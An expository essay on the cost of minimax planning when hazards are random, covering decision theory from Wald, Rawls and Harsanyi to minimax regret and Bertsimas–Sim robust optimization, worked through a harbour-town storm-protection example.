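# The cost of worst-case planning when the environment is actually benign

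## Chance, adversaries and what planning for the worst means

Worst-case planning is a way of deciding under uncertainty in which the planner lists what could happen, finds the largest loss each available plan could bring, and chooses the plan whose largest loss is smallest. The method comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide, and it assumes an opponent who responds to each plan by doing the most harm possible. Much of what people plan for, such as storms and machine failures, involves no opponent choosing when or where the damage happens. Someone who prepares for these events as if they were facing an enemy may pay every year for protection that is rarely needed.

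John von Neumann developed the rule for games. According to the web essay *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, the mathematician Abraham Wald extended it to decisions in general by treating uncertainty as the opposing player. The rule is called "maximin" when the planner counts gains and "minimax" when the planner counts losses. Wald's decision maker assumes, to be safe, that nature is an antagonist. A planner can use the rule without believing this, but the calculation is the same as if it were true. The worst-case rule had rivals early on. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, compared various criteria for playing such games by the axioms they satisfy.

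### Plans, states and losses

A harbour town must decide how much storm protection to buy for the coming year. A *plan* is an action the town could take, such as building a low wall. A *state of the world* describes everything outside the town's control that affects the result. This example needs only two states, a calm year and a severe one. The *loss* L(a, s) is a number that measures how bad the result is when the town chooses plan a and state s occurs. It includes the price of the plan, so a wall produces a loss even if no storm ever reaches it.

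The states can include what other people do. This is convenient for bookkeeping, but it hides the distinction between chance and an adversary, on which everything else depends, because a table of plans and states looks the same whether a storm or a saboteur determines the state.

### Four kinds of environment

In the easiest case, chance decides the state and the planner knows the odds. An insurer with decades of claims data is nearly in this position. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight proposed using the word "risk" only for such measurable cases and calling the rest "uncertainty".

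The odds of a chance event may also be unknown. Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook on games and decisions, use "uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Most real decisions fall between that and Knight's risk. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may not know the chance of rain but still be sure that it is between 5% and 99%. The planner's ignorance doesn't change how often the storm comes.

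Both cases are *stochastic environments*, where outcomes come from a probability distribution that does not depend on the planner's choice. The town may not know the probability of a severe year, but building a wall will not change that probability.

A third kind of environment responds to the plan without being hostile. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change traffic. The paper's smallest example is a biased coin. Each person has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the outcome occurs with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real link between feature and outcome, θ is the weight the forecaster gives the feature (the forecast is ½ + θX), and ε is the strength of the reaction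 to the forecast.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a forecaster who learned from data gathered before any forecast went out would set θ = 0.2 and forecast 70% for someone with X = +1. Acting on that forecast moves the true probability to 74%. Refitting to the new data gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and the weight settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75%. A forecaster who anticipated the reaction would set θ higher, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. The forecasts would then be somewhat off (83% against a true 77%), but the average squared error would be lower, because strong forecasts make the outcomes more predictable. Nobody here is trying to make the forecaster fail. The forecaster needs a model of the reaction, and a worst-case assumption is a poor substitute because reactions can also help. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mention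 disease forecasts, which guide interventions that slow the disease.

Lee and Zrnic also doubt that real environments are often purely reactive. They write the distribution of outcomes in round t as (1 − α)D(θ) + αP, where D(θ) is the part that responds to the deployed model, P reflects outside drift, such as seasonal or policy changes, and α is P's weight in the mixture. Both α and P can vary from round to round. Drift makes the best model harder to track, and feedback from the deployed model makes it harder to find in the first place. Refitting to the latest data works well when the drift is slow but can work badly when it is fast.

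An *adversarial environment* is one in which somebody chooses the outcomes to hurt the planner, possibly after seeing the plan. Luce and Raiffa write that the uncertainty in a game is due entirely to the unknown decisions of the other players. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes an "oblivious" adversary, who must choose every move before the start, from an "adaptive" one, who can respond to earlier rounds. The two are equally dangerous to a guard who walks a fixed and known route, since either can work out in advance where the guard will be. If the guard instead chooses the route by rolling a die each night, only the adaptive adversary can use the rolls of previous nights, and neither can use tonight's.

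The line between reaction and hostility is blurry. Perdomo and colleagues count it as performative when applicants adjust their details to pass a lending rule. Those applicants want the loan and harm the bank only as a by-product, but the bank may find it hard to tell the difference from its losses. The line between chance and malice is blurry too. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) treats them as two ends of a scale, with an adversary who may choose only from a permitted set of distributions. The environment is stochastic if the set contains a single distribution and fully adversarial if it contains every distribution.

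### Benign means unaimed

From here on, a *benign environment* means a stochastic environment faced by a planner who had prepared for an adversary. "Benign" means only that the harm is not deliberate, and such an environment can still kill a great many people.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener illustrated the contrast with two devils in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950s book on machines and society. The Manichaean devil is an opponent determined to win, who bluffs, hides his policy and changes it when anyone begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil is the resistance that nature offers, which may take all our resources to understand but doesn't change to thwart us. Wiener was writing about scientific discovery, where the worst outcome is usually that nature stays obscure, so the passage is not evidence that natural hazards are mild. His point about mistakes does apply to planning.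 A physicist can fail for years and keep the one experiment that worked, whereas a chess player who slips once finds "an alert adversary ready to take advantage of it". A weak spot in the harbour wall is dangerous in either case, but storms strike it only by chance, while an attacker targets it because it is weak.

Wiener also saw a danger in the opposite habit of expecting an honest opponent, which makes scientists easy for unprincipled people to fool in war and politics.

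Research on learning algorithms has a related vocabulary. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven, 2016) grades stochastic environments by their "friendliness", using a condition on how reliably the best choice does better than the others. Friendliness also doesn't depend on harmlessness, because adding the same large amount to the loss of every choice doesn't change how friendly the environment is.

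### One decision worked through

Suppose the harbour town has three plans. Doing nothing is free, but a severe year then causes damage of 100. Modest protection costs 10 and reduces that damage to 30. Full protection costs 35 and prevents all of it.

| Plan | Loss, calm year | Loss, severe year | Largest loss | Regret, calm year | Regret, severe year | Largest regret | Expected loss if 5% of years are severe |
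|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 5 |
| Modest protection | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Full protection | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The *minimax plan* is the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. The plans' largest losses are 100, 40 and 35, so the minimax plan is full protection. The calculation uses no probabilities, which is much of the rule's appeal to planners who don't know them. Philosophers of decision have long disagreed about whether that is a good enough reason to follow the rule.

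*Regret* is a plan's loss minus the loss of the best plan for what happened. In a calm year the best plan was to do nothing, at a loss of 0, so the regrets equal the losses. In a severe year the best plan was full protection, at a loss of 35, so the regret is 100 − 35 = 65 for the unprotected town and 40 − 35 = 5 for the modestly protected one. The *minimax regret* plan is the one whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is modest protection, whose largest regret is 10, compared with 65 for no protection and 35 for full protection. Minimax and minimax regret choose different plans because no plan can avoid 35 of the severe-year loss. Minimax includes that 35 in every plan's loss, so it treats wasting 35 in a calm year as no worse than losing an unavoidable 35 in a severe one. Regret subtracts the unavoidable part. If every state had a plan with zero loss, even a different plan for each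 state, losses and regrets would be equal and the two rules would agree.

Calculating *expected loss* requires probabilities, because it is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of a severe year, the expected loss is 100p for doing nothing, 10 + 30p for modest protection and 35 for full protection. Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/7, or about 14%, and modest protection has the lowest when p is between 1/7 and 5/6. Full protection has the lowest only if more than five years in six are severe.

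At 5% the figures are 5, 11.5 and 35, so full protection costs seven times as much as none. Over twenty years the fully protected town pays 700 for certain, while the unprotected town loses 100 on average. If the years are independent, the unprotected town has roughly a one in four chance of two or more severe years. It would need at least eight to end up worse off than the protected town, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

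If a town might not survive a loss of 100 even once, the loss should be set higher. With a loss of 1,000, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss only while p is below about 1%. At 5%, the town should buy modest protection, which has an expected loss of 11.5, compared with 50 for doing nothing. Chance alone is therefore reason enough to build something, but not the full wall. The loss without protection doesn't affect the comparison between modest and full protection, so the switch between them stays at p = 5/6. Modest protection already prevents most of the loss, though the conclusion would change if the remaining loss were itself ruinous.

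If a saboteur who wants to harm the town decides which years are severe, every year will be severe. A severe year is at least as bad for the town as a calm one under every plan, so the saboteur doesn't need to know which plan the town chose. Doing nothing then costs 100 a year, modest protection 40 and full protection 35. These are the numbers in the "largest loss" column, so the minimax plan, full protection, is also the cheapest plan against this opponent.

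The wall is a bargain against the saboteur, but against the weather, with a 5% chance of flooding, it adds 30 a year to the expected loss, or 23.5 compared with modest protection. The town could read the best choice off the table if it knew which environment it was in, but it usually doesn't. This difficulty is common. *A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2022) notes that researchers long studied stochastic and adversarial environments separately, although in practice the exact nature of the environment is rarely known. The town therefore has to weigh the wall's yearly cost against how likely a saboteur is and how far it trusts the 5% figure. It may also find a plan that costs less than the full wall and protects nearly as well.

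## The arguments for and against minimax when probabilities are unknown

The full wall looks wasteful only if the town believes the 5% figure, and the classic case for minimax concerns planners who have no such figure. Wald developed it for statisticians, who must make decisions (whether to accept a batch of shells or test a few more, for example) without knowing which probability distribution produced their data. He defined a procedure's risk under each possible distribution as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of testing. The statistician picks the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that such procedures exist under weak conditions, using results about zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses.

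Proving that a minimax procedure exists does not justify using it, and Wald offered little further justification. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald held only that, since nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature wanted to maximise the risk.

The political philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller justification in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought maximin reasonable:

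- The choosers cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or have very little confidence in them.
- They care little for anything they might gain above the level that maximin guarantees.
- The options they reject could end in outcomes they can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree, and he denied that it applied generally. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy, adding that the threats must be realistic. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to choose B.

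### Unknown probabilities

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues that no one can avoid using probabilities. He imagines a free choice between two bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if the candidate doesn't. Anyone who takes the first bet is treating a win as at least 50% likely, and anyone who takes the second is treating it as at most 50% likely. A planner who follows maximin is likewise treating the worst outcome as certain or nearly so, and can be faulted if that probability is foolish, even if the planner never stated it.

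This argument doesn't fit a well-known pattern of choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from Daniel Ellsberg's two urns, each holding 100 balls that are black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the player knows nothing about the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People are often indifferent between the colours within each urn but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because it would have to put both black and red from urn B below 50%, and the two must add up to 100%.

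Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the player has too little information to settle on one probability, so considers a set of them and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. If the player thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth a 40% chance of $100. They proved that a planner decides in this way exactly when the planner's preferences meet five conditions:

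- *Weak order.* The planner can rank any two plans, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- *Certainty-independence.* If the planner prefers f to g, the preference survives when a lottery replaces both plans, with the same probability, by a third plan whose result is the same in every state.
- *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
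- *Monotonicity.* A plan that does at least as well in every state is at least as good.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If the planner is indifferent between two plans, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

For any such planner there is a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

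Here E_P is the average under distribution P. If the planner is not indifferent between all plans, the preferences also determine C uniquely.

The dispute with Harsanyi is about the independence condition. Standard expected utility theory requires a preference to survive mixing with *any* third plan, which rules out a preference for hedging. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour for urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colours in the urn, and may reasonably value that. Harsanyi's claim that a rational person must use a single set of probabilities holds for people who accept this stronger condition. Many people violate it when choosing between the urns, though this does not show that they are right to.

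The theorem supports the harbour wall less than it appears to, because it does not fix the size of C. Wald's rule is the case where C contains every distribution that might be true. If a town is sure that the chance of a severe year is between 2% and 10%, its worst expected losses are 10 for doing nothing, 13 for modest protection and 35 for full protection, so it would do nothing. If the range extended to 30%, the losses would be 30, 19 and 35, and the town would choose modest protection. It would choose the full wall only if the range extended beyond 5/6.

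Sunstein accepts that some probabilities are unknown. He argues that people's choices can imply probabilities without showing that they know the odds, just as his two Labradors' choices do. He also rejects the common objection that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin, because it assumes that probabilities are available. The objection holds when the planner knows a range. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, spending any amount to remove it is hard to defend. Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems involve such ranges and that pure ignorance is rare.

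Gardiner's fourth condition is also hard to reconcile with the first because, as Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging its probability. Gardiner presumably means that a planner can recognise when a threat's probability is negligible without being able to estimate the probabilities of the others. That seems right, but such a planner still knows something about the odds, and maximin makes no further use of that knowledge.

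### Intolerable outcomes and small sacrifices

In Harsanyi's best-known example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying out the next day. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are being stuck with the poor job and dying in a plane crash. It therefore requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Someone who values the excellent job at 100, the dull one at 99 and death at 0 should fly if the risk of a crash is below 1%, and the risk on a real flight is far lower than that. Harsanyi adds that anyone who consistently followed maximin could never cross a street.

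Harsanyi's flight example doesn't refute Rawls, because it fails two of his conditions. Airlines have long accident records, and the traveller cares a good deal about the better job. Harsanyi's follow-up is harder to answer. He argues that maximin gives sensible advice only when it recommends much the same policies as maximising expected utility, and bad advice when the two differ. If he is right, Rawls's conditions identify the cases where maximin does no harm, and a planner who can check those conditions has little need for the rule.

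Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was a principle for large-scale institutions, not for small cases. Harsanyi answered that his own counterexamples scale up easily, such as from one doctor with two patients to a whole country's medical budget. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, interprets the disagreement as one between moral ideals, with Rawls modelling autonomy and reciprocity and Harsanyi modelling impersonality. On that reading, Rawls may be right about justice, but a harbour engineer can use little of his argument, because the moral reasons for leaving probabilities out of a social contract do not apply to a flood plan.

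Sunstein questions the condition that little is lost by following maximin. If a society can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for almost nothing, it should, and no special principle is needed to justify doing so. Real disputes are about precautions that involve large losses, such as keeping everyone at home, which would remove the worst case for every pandemic. Gardiner argued that climate change meets the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care little about that cost, since following maximin would mean far higher energy prices and probably more poverty. A precaution can also create uncertain dangers of its own, in which case maximin counts against it too.

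A defender can say that some outcomes are so bad that no gain makes up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes this reading of Gardiner's condition to Aldred. This reading defends the rule only by making the size of the gain irrelevant, so the objection from the flight to Chicago applies again. The traveller accepts a small chance of the worst possible outcome for a better job, and most people would call that reasonable.

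Sunstein's proposal keeps part of the case for maximin. Even without probabilities, a planner can often say how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and how much the safe option gives up. Suppose one option has outcomes between −5 and 10 and another has outcomes between −6 and 15. Maximin selects the first because −5 is better than −6. Whether that is wise depends on whether the one-point difference between the worst outcomes is trivial or a matter of life and death.

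The full harbour wall does badly by this test. Its worst loss is 35, against 40 for modest protection, so it reduces the loss by only 5 in a severe year but adds 25 in a calm one. Rawls's conditions could justify protecting the town against a loss of 100 if the town could not bear it, but they could hardly justify choosing the full wall over modest protection.

### The prior behind a minimax plan

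Harsanyi's objection that maximin relies on a hidden probability has an exact counterpart in statistics. A *prior* is the probability distribution that the planner assigns to the states of the world before seeing any data. R(s, a) is the expected loss of plan a in state s, and r(π, a) is the average of R(s, a) when the states have prior π. For each prior π, the plan a_π has the lowest average loss. The *least favourable prior* is the one for which this lowest average, r(π, a_π), is highest.

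Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives a short proof of the link. Suppose that the largest loss of a_π over all states is equal to its average loss under π. Then for any other plan a,

max over s of R(s, a) ≥ r(π, a) ≥ r(π, a_π) = max over s of R(s, a_π).

The first step holds because a maximum is never below an average, and the second because a_π is best on average under π. So no plan has a smaller maximum loss than a_π, which makes a_π a minimax plan. A similar argument shows that π is least favourable. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a matching pair when there are finitely many plans and states and the planner may choose among plans at random. In some infinite problems no single least favourable prior exists, only a sequence of priors that come closer and closer to being least favourable.

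The harbour town's least favourable priors put the chance of a severe year at 5/6 or more. At those odds the best the town can do is lose 35, by building the full wall. Choosing the wall by minimax is therefore the same as choosing it because at least five years in six will be severe. If the true probability is p, the cost of the mistake is

r(p, a_π) − r(p, a_p),

where a_p is the best plan for p. At 5% this is the wall's extra 30 a year. The cost of minimax in a benign world is the cost of acting on a wrong prior.

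The hidden prior can be far from common sense, as an estimation problem shows. Suppose the town has n years of records, X of them severe, and wants to estimate the true frequency θ with the smallest squared error. The obvious estimate is X/n, but the minimax estimate is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n). With 100 years of records, this amounts to adding ten imaginary years, five of them severe, so a town that has seen five severe years would estimate 9.1% instead of 5%.

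Hoff's formulas give an expected squared error of θ(1 − θ)/n for the obvious estimate and 1/(4(1 + √n)²), whatever θ is, for the minimax one. With a century of records, the minimax estimate has a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. The obvious estimate has a typical error of 5 points if half of all years are severe, which is the hardest case to estimate, but only 2.2 points if 5% are, which is probably closer to the town's true rate. The minimax estimate is more accurate only when θ is between about 29% and 71%, and this range shrinks as the records grow.

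The minimax estimate also depends on how the statistician scores errors. If the statistician divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that an error of a given size counts for more when the event is very rare or very common, the obvious estimate X/n becomes minimax.

### Savage's regret and the options on the menu

Leonard Savage, the statistician who did most to establish subjective probability, had a different objection. According to Giocoli, Savage thought that applying minimax to plain losses was ultra-pessimistic and could make evidence useless. Suppose the harbour town admits any yearly storm probability p between 0 and 1, and can base its choice on a century of records. Always building the full wall has an expected loss of 35 whatever p is. Under an alternative policy, the town builds only modest protection after a hundred calm years and the full wall otherwise. If p is 90%, a hundred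 calm years are extremely unlikely but possible, and modest protection would then have an expected loss of 37. The policy's expected loss at p = 90% is therefore slightly above 35, so minimax rejects it. Minimax also rejects every other policy that ever builds anything but the full wall, so the town builds the full wall even after a century without a storm.

Savage's remedy was to apply minimax to regret, which excludes the loss that no plan could have avoided. This gives a town reason to use its records. If it treats the frequency observed over a century as the true one, its largest expected regret stays below 1, compared with 10 if it chooses modest protection whatever the record shows.

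Minimax regret also implies a milder prior. If the town can randomise, the least favourable prior for regret puts the chance of a severe year at 1/7, where doing nothing and modest protection are equally good. That is still nearly three times 5%, but far below 5/6.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the other options ranks best. Suppose an insurer offers the town a contract that costs 60 and pays 160 in a severe year. With the contract, the town would lose 60 in a calm year and break even in a severe one, because the payout would cover both the premium and 100 of storm damage.

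| Plan | Loss, calm year | Loss, severe year | Largest regret without the contract on offer | Largest regret with it on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Modest protection | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Full protection | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Insurance contract | 60 | 0 | – | 60 |

Before the offer, the town following minimax regret builds modest protection. After it, the town turns the contract down and builds the full wall instead, even though the weather and the walls haven't changed. Plain minimax and expected loss both avoid this problem, because a plan's largest loss and its expected loss don't depend on which other plans are available.

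Savage defended the rule as a way for groups to compromise. Suppose one member of the town council thinks 1% of years are severe and another thinks 90% are. By their own estimates, modest protection costs the first member 9.3 more than the best plan and the second member 2 more. Doing nothing would cost the second member 55 more, and the full wall would cost the first 34 more. Modest protection is the best compromise in the sense that its largest extra cost to any member is the smallest of the three. Adding an option can reasonably change the compromise, because some members may prefer the new option. This is a decent defence for a council or a scientific community, but it doesn't help a single planner, and by 1961 Savage himself was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

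Writers on precaution disagree about which decision rule counts as precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and iron acetate might save it. The treatment would do some harm to animals that drink the water (−5), and the death of the lake counts as −12. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die regardless. Under maximin, the lake should not be treated, because the worst result is treating it and having it die anyway (−17). Under minimax regret, it should be treated, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it.

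Hansson prefers maximin here, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case. But maximin rejects treatment because of the state in which nothing could have saved the lake, which seems a poor reason not to try. Minimax regret also has a hidden assumption. It recommends treatment whenever the side effects are below 6, half the value of the lake, just as a planner would if they thought the treatment had an even chance of being needed and working.

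### Hazards with and without a long record

The premise that probabilities are unknown fails for a hazard with a long record, because the town can choose a plan without knowing the exact figure. If five years in a hundred were severe, a standard 95% confidence interval for the annual probability runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, provided that the climate and the harbour have stayed much the same. Anywhere in that interval, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if a severe year costs 100, and modest protection has the lowest if it costs 1,000, so the full wall isn't the best choice in either case.

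An outcome can still be intolerable after a long record has shown how likely it is. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are vague, and risk avoidance means giving worse scenarios more weight for their own sake. A long record weakens only the first reason, so a town that could not survive one bad flood may still pay more than the expected damage to prevent it. But the town doesn't need minimax to make that decision, because it is weighing a known chance of flooding against a known price of prevention.

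Records are less informative about events too rare to be expected within the period they cover. A century without a given kind of disaster is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a yearly chance of up to about 3%. When the loss would be catastrophic, the difference between 3% and one in a million may determine the decision.

Without a record, the premise that probabilities are unknown mostly holds, though they can often be placed within a wide range. The premise that little is lost needs separate support, because not knowing the probability of a disaster doesn't show that preventing it would cost little. In an easy case that Sunstein describes, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting whatever the probabilities. He has no such answer for a technology worth $900 million that also has an unknown probability of doing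 exceptionally serious harm.

Minimax also needs a limit on the possible harm. Hoff shows that when a statistician estimates an average from data whose variance could be arbitrarily large, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk and is therefore trivially minimax. A planner facing a new hazard whose damage has no known ceiling can be in the same position. Someone has to decide which disasters are too far-fetched to count before minimax can rank the options, and without a record of past damage that decision rests largely on judgement.

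## Budgeted uncertainty sets and the price of robustness

Robust optimization is the branch of mathematics that computes worst-case plans for problems with many uncertain numbers. The planner chooses an *uncertainty set*, which contains the values of those numbers for which the plan must work. The plan is not guaranteed to work for values outside the set. A large set gives a safe but expensive plan, so researchers have spent decades looking for smaller sets that still cover nearly everything likely to happen.

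Suppose the harbour town has $20 million and wants to build as many sections of sea wall as it can. A section should cost $100,000, but the price could be up to $20,000 higher or lower. In the *nominal problem*, where the planner sets every uncertain number to its best estimate, the town orders 200 sections. If prices are as likely to be above the estimate as below it, that plan goes over budget about half the time.

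### Why full protection costs so much

In 1973, the operations researcher Allen Soyster published a method that removes this risk completely. It requires a plan to hold even if every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. The town must therefore budget $120,000 per section and can order only 166.

That is a lot of wall to give up for a very unlikely event. If each price independently comes out $20,000 high or $20,000 low with equal chance, the probability that all 166 come out high is about one in 10⁵⁰. High and low prices mostly cancel out. The total error of n independent prices has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) that grows like √n, because it is the variances that add up and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum. Soyster's reserve grows like n. The gap between the two widens as the project gets bigger:

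| Sections | Expected cost | Reserve for every price at its worst | Reserve that keeps the chance of an overrun below about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500,000 | $100,000 (20%) | $100,000 (20%) |
| 100 | $10 million | $2 million (20%) | $486,000 (4.9%) |
| 200 | $20 million | $4 million (20%) | $678,000 (3.4%) |
| 2,000 | $200 million | $40 million (20%) | $2.1 million (1.1%) |

With its $20 million, the town could order 193 sections and still have less than a 1% chance of an overrun. Soyster's method gives up the 34 sections almost entirely to protect against price combinations that would almost never occur by chance.

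### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

The wall is a simple case of a linear constraint,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

where xⱼ is how much the planner does of activity j, aⱼ is what a unit of it uses up, and b is the amount available. Each uncertain coefficient aⱼ equals its best estimate āⱼ plus dⱼzⱼ. Here dⱼ is the largest possible error, and zⱼ, between −1 and 1, is the fraction of that error that occurs. The plan's *exposure* to coefficient j is vⱼ = dⱼ|xⱼ|, the most that this one error could add to the left-hand side. An uncertainty set is then a rule about which combinations of z₁, …, zₙ the plan must withstand, and each rule implies a safety margin that the planner must leave below b.

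| Set | Errors it allows | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Box (Soyster) | every zⱼ between −1 and 1 | Σ vⱼ |
| Ellipsoid (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski) | Σ zⱼ² ≤ Ω² | Ω √(Σ vⱼ²) |
| Budgeted set (Bertsimas and Sim) | every zⱼ between −1 and 1, and Σ \|zⱼ\| ≤ Γ | the sum of the Γ largest vⱼ |

Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski developed the ellipsoidal approach in the late 1990s. Their set, whose size is controlled by a parameter Ω, leaves out the corners of the box, where many errors are large together. If the errors are independent, have mean zero and stay within their ranges, the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). A planner who accepts a failure probability of ε can therefore set Ω = √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is about 3.03 for 1%. When Ω is above 1, the ellipsoid also includes single errors larger than any that can occur, so modellers often keep only the part inside the box. *Robust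 Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* (2026) uses such an "ellipsoid-box" set with the same formula for Ω.

The square root in the ellipsoid's margin makes a linear problem nonlinear, which is manageable when activities can take any value but awkward when many decisions are yes or no. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim kept the problem linear by giving each constraint a *budget of uncertainty* Γ, a limit on how many of its coefficients may take their worst values at once. A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem and a budget of n gives Soyster's. The budget can be fractional. With Γ = 2.5, two coefficients can take their worst values and a third can move halfway to its worst value.

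*Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (Goerigk and Khosravi, 2023) lists several later variants of the budgeted set. One places separate limits on small, medium and large errors. Another, the locally budgeted set, gives each group of coefficients its own limit, which would suit a town whose suppliers fall into separate regions.

### Turning the budget into a linear program

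For a given plan, the margin is the answer to a small maximisation problem:

β(x, Γ) = max Σ vⱼzⱼ, subject to Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

The solution is to allocate the budget to the largest exposures first. If the exposures are 9, 6, 4 and 1, a budget of 2 gives a margin of 9 + 6 = 15, and a budget of 2.5 adds half of the third exposure, giving 15 + 2 = 17.

This doesn't yet produce a plan, because the exposures change with the plan and the maximisation sits inside the planner's own problem. Bertsimas and Sim removed it with linear-programming duality, which replaces a maximisation by a matching minimisation with the same answer:

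β(x, Γ) = min (Γλ + Σ pⱼ), subject to λ + pⱼ ≥ vⱼ, λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

It is easy to see that the second expression is never too small. For any permitted zⱼ, λ and pⱼ,

Σ vⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ (λ + pⱼ)zⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σ pⱼ.

The best λ is the marginal value of a unit of budget, and pⱼ is the amount, if any, by which exposure j exceeds λ. In the example with Γ = 2.5, λ is 4 and the excesses are 5, 2, 0 and 0, so the margin is 2.5 × 4 + 7 = 17, as before.

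The planner can now require

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b

and let the solver choose λ and the pⱼ together with the plan. Any choice that satisfies the inequality proves that the plan is safe against the whole set. The new problem has about twice as many variables, but it is still linear, and ordinary software can solve it.

The rule works especially well when every decision is yes or no and the uncertain numbers are costs to minimise. For a fixed λ, the robust problem is the nominal problem with the cost of item j raised by dⱼ − λ wherever that is positive. Only n + 1 values of λ need checking, namely 0 and each dⱼ. A town that can quickly find the cheapest route or assignment when it knows the costs can therefore find the robust one by solving the same kind of problem n + 1 times. When the uncertainty is instead a plain list of scenarios, Goerigk and Khosravi note that many standard problems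 become NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly) with as few as two scenarios.

### How large the budget should be

A plan that budgets for errors in 34 of 200 coefficients will probably still hold even if all 200 estimates are wrong, because some of the errors help. The following argument shows how probable this is when the errors are independent with symmetric distributions and Γ is a whole number. Let ηⱼ be the actual error in coefficient j as a fraction of the largest possible error, counted as positive when it hurts.

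1. The constraint can fail only if Σ vⱼηⱼ is larger than the sum of the Γ largest exposures.
2. Let v* be the smallest of those Γ exposures. Subtracting their terms from both sides and dividing by v* shows that failure requires Σ wⱼηⱼ > Γ, where the weight wⱼ is 1 for the Γ largest exposures and vⱼ/v*, which is at most 1, for the others.
3. For any θ > 0, failure therefore means that exp(θ Σ wⱼηⱼ) is larger than exp(θΓ). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−θΓ) times the average of exp(θ Σ wⱼηⱼ).
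4. Independence splits that average into n factors, each at most exp(θ²/2), so the probability is at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). The choice θ = Γ/n makes this smallest and gives

P(failure) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

With 200 coefficients, this bound guarantees a failure chance of at most 1% when the budget Γ is 42.9. Bertsimas and Sim also proved a sharper bound by comparing the errors with tosses of a fair coin, the least favourable symmetric case. It is roughly 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This lowers the budget needed for a 1% failure chance to about 1 + 2.33√n, or 33.9 for 200 coefficients. The last column of the wall table uses these budgets.

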